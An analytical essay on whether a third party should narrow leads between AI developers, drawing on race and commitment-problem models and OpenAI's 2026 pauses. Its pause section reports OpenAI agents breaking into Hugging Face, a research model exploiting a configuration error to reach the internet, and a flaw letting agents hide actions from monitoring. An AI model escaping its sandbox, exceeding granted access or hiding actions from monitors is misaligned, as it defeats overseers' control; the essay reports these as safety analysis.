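A developer that is well ahead has time to be careful. Suppose it leads by eight months and wants to spend six months testing a dangerous new model. It can finish the tests and still release first. If a cloud company rents the follower enough chips to cut the lead to two months, the same tests would leave the leader four months behind. The leader might then cut the tests short, so a third party that stops one company from dominating might also make an accident more likely.

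The objection that narrowing the gap makes AI less safe depends on the leader using its lead for safety. A reckless leader with an eight-month lead might use that time to get further ahead.

### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

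A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and one of them considers cutting its own by a small amount ε:

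1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it expects to gain *se*ε/µ.
3. It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%.

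Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

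More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. But adding teams can lower it when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

In every column, the race is safest when teams have no information about capability, which is a problem for a balancer that needs to know who is ahead. But the effect of information may depend on what teams would otherwise believe. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites work in which a team that overestimates its rival spends too much on capability, and other work in which a team that learns it is far behind gives up.

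The version in which everyone knows everyone's capability states the objection to balancing most directly. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To win, the follower would have to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so it can expect at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is safe from being undercut as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, so the highest safety level it can afford is

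*s* = Δ/*e*.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.4 and *e* = 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If a balancer's chips raise the follower to 0.7, the risk becomes 90%.

Under the formula, halving the enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead. A balancer could therefore narrow the gap without making the leader less careful if it also made losing less harmful, for example by requiring the winner to share access to its models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar quantity for countries, the winner's advantage *W*, which leaves the loser of a safe race with 1 − *W*. It argues that self-interest could lead both the front-runner and the laggard to accept a moratorium.

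### Which developer should get cheap compute

A cloud company or government that discounts compute changes what developers can spend on safety as well as how close they are. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied this choice for an outsider that wants to reduce the risk of disaster. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

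*p* = *BX*ₚ^β and *s* = *AX*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ).

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute it devotes to each, *A* and *B* are its productivity at each, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute helps. The important number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as a system improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its chance of not causing a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*). In the main version, losing developers can cause disasters too. If *s* is 4 for each of two developers, each has an 80% chance of not causing a disaster, and the chance that neither does is 64%.

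If developers are identical and all pay the same price, more expensive compute makes AI safer only when θ, the difficulty of making stronger systems safe, is greater than α/β. For example, if α = β = 0.5 and developers double the compute they use for both purposes, their safety score *s* falls by about 29% at θ = 2 but rises by about 19% at θ = 0.5. Cheaper chips for everyone could therefore make AI safer or less safe, depending on θ.

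A compute discount for one developer can reduce safety at first, because it intensifies the race. But if the discount is large enough, the rivals can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can devote its cheap compute to safety. Jensen and colleagues found that the chance of a disaster then falls towards zero. This holds only if the developer values capability solely for winning the race. A company that earned more from each improvement would have a reason to keep increasing capability.

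Their result on unequal developers is the most relevant to a balancer. In their example, one developer is twice as productive at turning compute into performance, and the third party can halve the price of compute for either. When safety gets moderately harder as performance rises, which they think is more likely, it is best to subsidise the more productive developer, because helping the other would narrow the gap and push both to cut corners on safety. When safety gets much harder, it is best to subsidise neither. When safety gets barely harder, or even easier, helping the less productive developer can be safer, because a wider gap would force it to skimp on safety.

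The last case also depends on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, subsidising the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where performance makes safety harder.

However, a laboratory can be behind and still be more productive than the leaders. This may be true of some Chinese laboratories, which get close to the leaders with far less compute. A balancer that gave them chips would help the follower and still act on the advice of Jensen and colleagues.

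In the model, supporting the more careful developer reliably reduces the risk of disaster only if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developers differ less, helping the careful one can make its rival reduce its safety efforts by more than the careful one increases its own. It can even be safer to subsidise the developer that worries less about a disaster, because that developer then needs to take fewer risks and the careful one will take few anyway.

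Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many values but did not prove them for all. In their model, developers also choose only once and cannot enter or leave the race. This last assumption matters for a balancer, whose help may decide whether the follower survives.

### Why an equal race can also slow down

In two economic models from 2026, more competitors bring more danger. In one of them, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to put more of the total into speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Consolidation can help in some conditions, but so can adding a cautious public developer, so the kind of entrant matters as well as the number of firms.

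Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best experts. He assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if three laboratories race, which in the model implies 53% with two and 81% with four or five. In the model, a common speed limit chosen for the laboratories' joint benefit would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. The 75% is a judgement from another group's scenario, which Gan calls illustrative, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

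In his model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the reward for arriving a month earlier (7.5%), and π is the winner's share of the industry's value (half). For three laboratories the threshold is about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. Most of the difference comes from the prize, because each laboratory hopes to take it from the others.

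Removing the possibility of a lead has the opposite effect from shrinking it. Gan shows that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Real open releases come months late and omit private research, so part of the race would remain. Giving a follower extra chips would not have this slowing effect, because each side could still hope to pull ahead.

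Competitors can also restrain each other when they can observe and respond to each other's choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low and limit their speed when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

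Suppose that if both firms raced, their profits would grow by 10% a year, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Slowing to the speed of safety research would reduce their growth by 5 percentage points. Both firms would be better off slowing down if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above about 5% a year.

In the pacing outcome, the follower races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold and waits. Two tied firms pause together if they are not too far above the threshold. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The opposite holds in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where information raises the risk because teams choose once and cannot react.

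A laboratory experiment gives another reason to help a follower. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 341 participants played a race in which the unsafe option was faster and paid better. They chose it often even in the version with the highest personal risk, and falling behind made them more likely to choose it. A balancer might therefore make the follower more careful but the leader less careful. Companies might behave differently because, unlike the players, they have engineers, customers and regulators.

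Governments may be harder to reassure than companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials afraid of falling behind a rival could accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. This is a prediction, and no government has yet faced such a stark choice.

### The danger of an unchecked winner

Most of these models end when someone wins the race, so they don't cover how the winner uses its AI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, so its AI causes no disaster. A company that then used obedient AI to take over a government would count as a success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two equal players and acknowledges as a limitation that the real race may include other companies and smaller states. Its model therefore cannot show what happens when a third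 party helps a weaker player.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, focuses on the danger of one project winning and compares several competing projects with one that absorbs them all. A single project would face less racing within the West and could pool everyone's compute. If this gave the United States a longer lead over China, the United States could pause once the systems became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying harder to steal American models.

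Several projects would also make it harder for one group to seize power. Rival developers have the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it, so a secret loyalty in one company's models would be easier to find. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems instead of keeping them to themselves. A single project would probably work so closely with the US government that the two were no longer independent. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make such a project keep a promise to respect checks and balances once it had enormous power.

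They conclude, with great uncertainty, that one project would probably be worse. They could be wrong if only a single project can protect its models from theft, if regulation cannot slow a race among Western companies, or if China lacks the chips to respond. Their view also depends on their estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from AI escaping control is less than 10%. Anyone who took Gan's figure of 75% seriously would worry much more about racing.

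One proposal would limit a lead without removing it. The leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts improvements in methods as well as chips. If it grew tenfold a year, rivals who bought the weights would be about a year behind. The leader would still have time for safety tests, and its rivals would never fall hopelessly behind. But a year might be too long a lead if AI had begun to speed up AI research.

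Forethought's later work examines both dangers further. *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first successful project could become a de facto world government if AI improved quickly enough. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explores what kind of shared project would be worth having. In a podcast about the series, Forethought compares projects run by the UN, by one government, by companies and by coalitions. The comparison includes a model based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure.

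### Weighing accidents against seizures of power

The table illustrates how the two dangers interact, using assumed inputs rather than estimates. There is a 20% chance that a developer's leaders would try to seize power. Each rival has a separate chance of stopping an attempt, which is 75% for a strong rival and 25% for a weak one. A lone developer has a 4% chance of causing a serious accident, and competition raises this to 6% for each of two developers and 8% for each of five.

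| Developers | Risk of accident | Risk of seizure of power, strong rivals | Risk of seizure of power, weak rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Five | 34% | 0.4% | 28% |

When rivals are strong, the chance of at least one of these disasters is 23% with one developer, 20% with two and 34% with five. Two developers are the least dangerous because the second checks the first without adding much risk of an accident. When rivals are weak, extra developers make a seizure of power more likely, because more people might attempt one and nobody can reliably stop them.

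A balancer that strengthens the weaker of two developers could move the pair from the last column towards the one before it. The risk of a seizure of power would fall from 28% to 10%. The help would do more good than harm overall as long as the accident risk, which starts at 12%, stayed below about 29%. With five developers, strong rivals already prevent almost every seizure, so a balancer that added a sixth would mostly add accidents.

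### What the pauses of 2026 show

OpenAI slowed its research twice in 2026 while its competitors were close behind or level. The first slowdown came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for the company's latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work it monitored.

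Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was only partial, with smaller training runs, other research and product work continuing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's decision to press on.

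In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

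Anthropic has also held models back over safety concerns, although delaying a release costs revenue without necessarily slowing research. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. A speed limit would have this effect if it also stopped followers from catching up.

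OpenAI's pauses count against the strongest form of the objection, that close competition makes any restraint impossible. But both were short and followed security failures that the company had its own reasons to fix. A company that stops for two weeks to repair a known fault might still refuse to wait a year for research into a danger it has not yet seen. Nobody can tell how much longer OpenAI would have paused if it had held a comfortable lead.

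The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If each day of delay reduced the danger as much as slower research does in Gan's model, a 25-day wait by one of three laboratories would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74.4%. The same wait by all three would lower it to about 73.2%, and a common pace that delayed all three by a year would lower it to 47%.

The industry has not agreed to anything like that. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan finds that audits would help if they made laboratories devote more of their compute to safety. Raising that share from 5% to 25% would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the laboratories would respond by racing faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work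 in the long term.

A balancer could attach safety conditions to its compute. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper compute if it commits to a certain level of safety. A cloud company could offer these terms to both developers, or only to the follower, which would then have to meet the standard to catch up.

Somebody would have to check that they complied. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

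## What keeps a self-interested balancer balancing

A cloud company that offered the follower cheap compute with safety conditions attached would have to turn down better offers from the leader year after year. Its willingness would depend on what it gained from the balance and what the leader could offer it to stop helping the follower. The table compares three kinds of balancer. A neutral balancer, as the term is used here, has no AI products and no stake in any developer, although it does take sides when one developer pulls ahead.

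| Balancer | Gains from balance | Gains from siding with the leader | Gains from taking the lead | What it can bring to bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as a public compute programme | Fulfils its purpose | Perhaps funding or access to models | Little at first, though its managers may come to want it | Rules, information and usually little compute |
| Commercial, such as a cloud company or chip supplier | Several strong customers, and higher prices when they compete | The highest rent, paid now | The profits from the best model | Chips, data centres and credit |
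| National, such as a middle power | A choice of suppliers and more independence | Access to models, trade and military protection | Security and wealth, though few states could afford the attempt | Export controls, laws, public money and chokepoints |

A neutral balancer has the least reason to defect, but it also has the least compute. SpaceX's May agreements with Anthropic covered about 65 times as many chips as NAIRR's original capacity in H100-equivalents. A balancer may also stop being neutral. OpenAI began as a non-profit meant to check Google, but within two years its head of research wanted an overwhelming hardware advantage.

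### Why the leader's promise is hard to believe

Suppose continued balance is worth 20 to a balancer, and the leader offers 60 for its support, to be paid after the leader has won. If the leader breaks its promise, the balancer gets nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the leader keeps it. The balancer should accept only if

60*q* > 20, or *q* > 1/3.

The threshold is higher if a broken promise would cost the balancer something it already has. If the leader would also take away business worth 40 when it broke its promise, the condition becomes 60*q* − 40(1 − *q*) > 20, and *q* has to be above 60%. The threshold is lower if the balancer expects the balance to collapse anyway. If the balance has only a 10% chance of surviving even with its help, refusing the original offer is worth 2, and the balancer should accept if *q* is above about 3%. Such pessimism would also make it easier for Washington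 to draw members out of a coalition one at a time.

The leader could promise more than 60, but a larger promise gives it more to gain by not paying. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) calls this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a bargain to a fight, but at least one would later have a reason to break the bargain. He compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim never gets a chance to retaliate.

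Fearon applies this to a rising state and a declining one. Once the rising state is stronger, it can demand everything the declining state would give up to avoid a war. It cannot commit now to demanding less later, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. Fearon stresses that neither side has to be greedy or mistaken about the other. The declining state may not expect an attack, but it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. Similarly, a cloud company could trust the leader's current managers and still worry about the prices it would get if the leader became its only large customer.

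Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much a rising party can credibly promise. Two parties share a benefit worth 1 each year. If each values next year's benefit at 90% of this year's (δ = 0.9), the whole stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Let *M* be the value of what the rising party could secure by force from next year onwards. Nobody would believe a promise that left it with less than *M*, so the most it can offer today is

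1 + δ(*B* − *M*).

Suppose the balancer could secure 3 by opposing the rising party now. If *M* is 4, the rising party can credibly offer 6.4, so the balancer could accept a deal. If *M* is 9, it can credibly offer only 1.9, so the balancer should resist. If the rising party were about to become strong enough to take everything at no cost, it could credibly offer only the current year's benefit. Its promises therefore become less believable as the balancer's help becomes more decisive.

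Fearon describes a remedy that European states sometimes used. A state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains, so they had less reason to attack it. The leading AI developer could likewise give the balancer a copy of its best model, or chips it could not take back. But if the developer gave away enough to make its promise safe to rely on, it could still be challenged, and the balancer would not really have given up the balance.

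Courts can enforce contracts between companies, which limits how far the argument applies to them. If OpenAI broke a contract with Amazon, Amazon could sue, and today no AI developer is strong enough to ignore an American court. The commitment problem is more serious between states, and it would be more serious between companies if a developer's AI became powerful enough to control the government that enforces its contracts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states and claims that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. A government that distrusted the leading state's promises might therefore attack instead of balancing.

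### Why a company might accept anyway

The commitment problem protects the balance only if the leader pays after it gets help. If the leader pays 30 of the 60 in cash beforehand, the balancer is better off accepting even if it never receives the rest. A company with a large income can pay in advance like this, and SpaceX's tenants already pay every month.

Cash is especially attractive to owners who discount the future heavily. Suppose the 20 is what receiving 2 a year forever is worth to an owner with a discount rate of 10%. At a rate of 30%, the same income is worth about 6.7, so the owner would give up the balance for 7 in cash. A neocloud with loan payments due next month may have to discount the future this heavily.

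The leader could also buy the whole company. Its shareholders would take the money and would not have to trust the leader afterwards. Losing the balancer would mostly harm the follower and the public, who have no vote on the sale. Merger control is the main protection against such a purchase.

A balancer can also give up its position so gradually that it never has a good moment to refuse. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory a state concedes makes its opponent stronger. If power shifts smoothly, the state never fights, because it is just as well off conceding each new demand as fighting. A cloud company that leased the leader 10 megawatts at a time could end up with no capacity left for the follower without ever signing a lease that seemed decisive.

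A sudden jump in power, by contrast, can lead to a fight if it is large enough. In Powell's version, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the opponent's chance of winning must jump by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to ensure a fight. If *d* is 20%, that is 25 percentage points. Powell thinks jumps this large are unlikely in disputes over territory. They might be more likely in AI if systems began to improve themselves, but a balancer would have to anticipate the jump.

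### Four ways to stop balancing

A balancer may sell to the leader because the leader pays most. Leasing to a follower instead could cost a landlord billions of dollars a year in lost rent, and its shareholders would question the decision. Governments can also tire of such costs, as Saudi Arabia did in 1985 when it stopped cutting its oil output for other producers' benefit.

Seeking the lead is harder to recognise, because a company trying to overtake the leader also restrains it for a while. OpenAI's early work made Google less dominant, whether OpenAI's founders wanted to balance Google or overtake it. The difference becomes clear when the challenger catches up, because a balancer would then stop building up its own position or start helping whoever had fallen behind.

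A supplier that profits from a close race may help the trailing developer just as a balancer would, but it would lose sales if the race slowed. Observers could therefore learn more about its motives from how it responds to a proposed limit on the pace of development than from which developer gets its chips. A supplier that wanted only to prevent dominance could accept a limit that kept the developers level.

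Finally, a government may prevent a balancer from helping the follower even when the balancer wants to, as with the Dutch restrictions on ASML's sales to China. Having several cloud companies provides little protection, because the five largest owners of AI compute are all American. A single US government order could stop them all from supplying a foreign follower at once.

### Devices that could hold a balancer to its role

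Fearon notes that the declining side has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later instead of accepting harsher terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no need to fight now. A balancer can try to bind itself this way by fixing a trigger in advance. For example, a cloud company could promise its next data centre to the follower if any developer passed 40% of the world's compute.

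The trigger would have to come early. At the growth rates in the earlier example, a trigger at 40% would leave only a year before the leader passed half the total. New capacity would probably arrive too late, so the company would need chips it could redirect at once. It would also need a way to measure the leader's share that the leader could not evade, for example by renting compute through other companies.

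OpenAI proposed a different kind of trigger on 30 November 2026. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI can surpass human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

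A number agreed in advance is harder to dispute than a general promise to be careful. But perplexity is only a rough guide to danger, because further training or better tools can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The limits would also apply to both followers and leaders. They could give a follower time to catch up or stop it from doing so, depending on which developers had already crossed them.

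Long leases to followers make it expensive for a balancer to accept the leader's offer later. In the example above, if the balancer thinks the leader has an even chance of keeping its promise, the offer of 60 is worth 30 and the balancer accepts. If accepting also means breaking a lease with the follower at a cost of 12, the offer is worth only 18 and the balancer refuses. The follower also has a strong reason to enforce the lease, unlike the public, which may never learn of a broken promise.

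But the leader could pay the penalty, pay the follower to give up the lease, or rent the chips from the follower if the contract allowed subletting. All three companies might gain from such a deal, so a lease would be more secure if a regulator had to approve any transfer to the leader. Another clause could end the lease if the follower took the lead, leaving the balancer free to change sides.

Separating compute from model-building would stop a landlord from taking its chips back to train its own models. It would also give the landlord a reason to want competition, because its rent in the earlier auction would fall by about half if one leader eliminated the other. The landlord would still have little reason to help a third developer, and it could sell most of its chips to whichever leader bid more.

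Under shared control, several people or institutions have to agree before a balancer can change its policy. Suppose the leader has a 30% chance of winning over any one trustee. Its chance of success falls to about 22% if it needs two out of three trustees, and to about 3% if it needs all three. These figures assume the trustees decide independently. If the same government can pressure all of them, three trustees may be no safer than one. Requiring all three to agree would also make it harder for the balancer to act when it should.

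OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested sharing control on a much larger scale. Governments could set up a project that many existing developers would join, or developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, with an international authority to enforce the limit. Either arrangement would reduce each company's freedom to seek the lead, but the companies and states with the most to gain from leading would have to agree to it.

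Public reporting could make the commitment problem less severe. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro on states that invest in weapons. If rivals can see an investment fully and it takes time to pay off, they can deter it before the balance of power changes, so war requires some uncertainty about whether power is shifting. This argument fits data centres fairly well, since a published lease would give others months to react before the chips were running. It does not fit better training methods, which a developer can use immediately and keep secret.

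Reports are also more useful if the balancer does not choose what goes in them. As a public benefit corporation, OpenAI must publish an annual report on the benefits it provides, but its board decides which benefits and harms to include, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed the price and exit terms of its lease to Anthropic, which better help an outsider predict whether the lease will last.

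### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter describes a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to join a leader, which would increase concentration. If OpenAI had combined its compute with Anthropic's in December 2025, the pair would have had about 48% of the compute of the five large American laboratories. The Charter was meant to prevent a race that left no time for safety. The promise is still a good test of binding devices, because OpenAI would have to keep it when breaking it was most tempting.

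The trigger leaves a lot of room for argument. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The trigger depends on a forecast of when someone will build it, and one expert might give a rival a 40% chance within two years while another gives it 60%. The world's AI compute would grow about 11-fold in that time at its recent growth rate, so either forecast could soon look wrong. OpenAI could also argue that it was closer to AGI than the rival, or that the rival was not careful enough.

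The Charter does not name anyone to settle such disputes, a gap it shares with Musk's claimed right to take compute back from Anthropic. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI would presumably make the first judgement. The non-profit's board could have the final say, since the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides for the non-profit to keep control of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers the deal's most important concession to be that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. But OpenAI's managers could argue that helping a competitor is a business decision, to which this duty would not apply.

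The board is also not very independent of the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreement, nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine would have to decide whether a business they help run should give up the race. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026.

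Even a board willing to tell OpenAI to stop competing might fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* recounts that he was back within five days after pressure from Microsoft and the staff, and that a new board took over. Investors and employees would have even more to lose from an order to stop competing than they did from Altman's dismissal.

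An outsider could try to enforce the promise. Delaware News (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware non-profit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She could argue that ignoring the Charter betrayed the mission, but it is unclear whether a court would treat the Charter as binding. Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission, because the jury decided in May 2026 only that he had sued too late.

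It is also doubtful whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by its promise to step aside. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, sets out five principles and mentions neither the Charter nor that promise. Euronews (2026) reported the omission the next day. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it continues its own work, but it could then resume competing. He also promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but does not explain the omission.

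The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026. By then, however, OpenAI (2026) had named in a public policy agenda Altman's five principles as the guide to its work. The Charter's promise was therefore still published after OpenAI had stopped citing it, and a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

OpenAI's more recent *People must remain in control of the future*, published with the November proposal, argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. That is a reason to keep several developers in the race, whereas the Charter would have OpenAI drop out. OpenAI also cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. OpenAI could more easily keep a promise under such standards, but only if its competitors made the same promise and somebody could check that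 they kept it.
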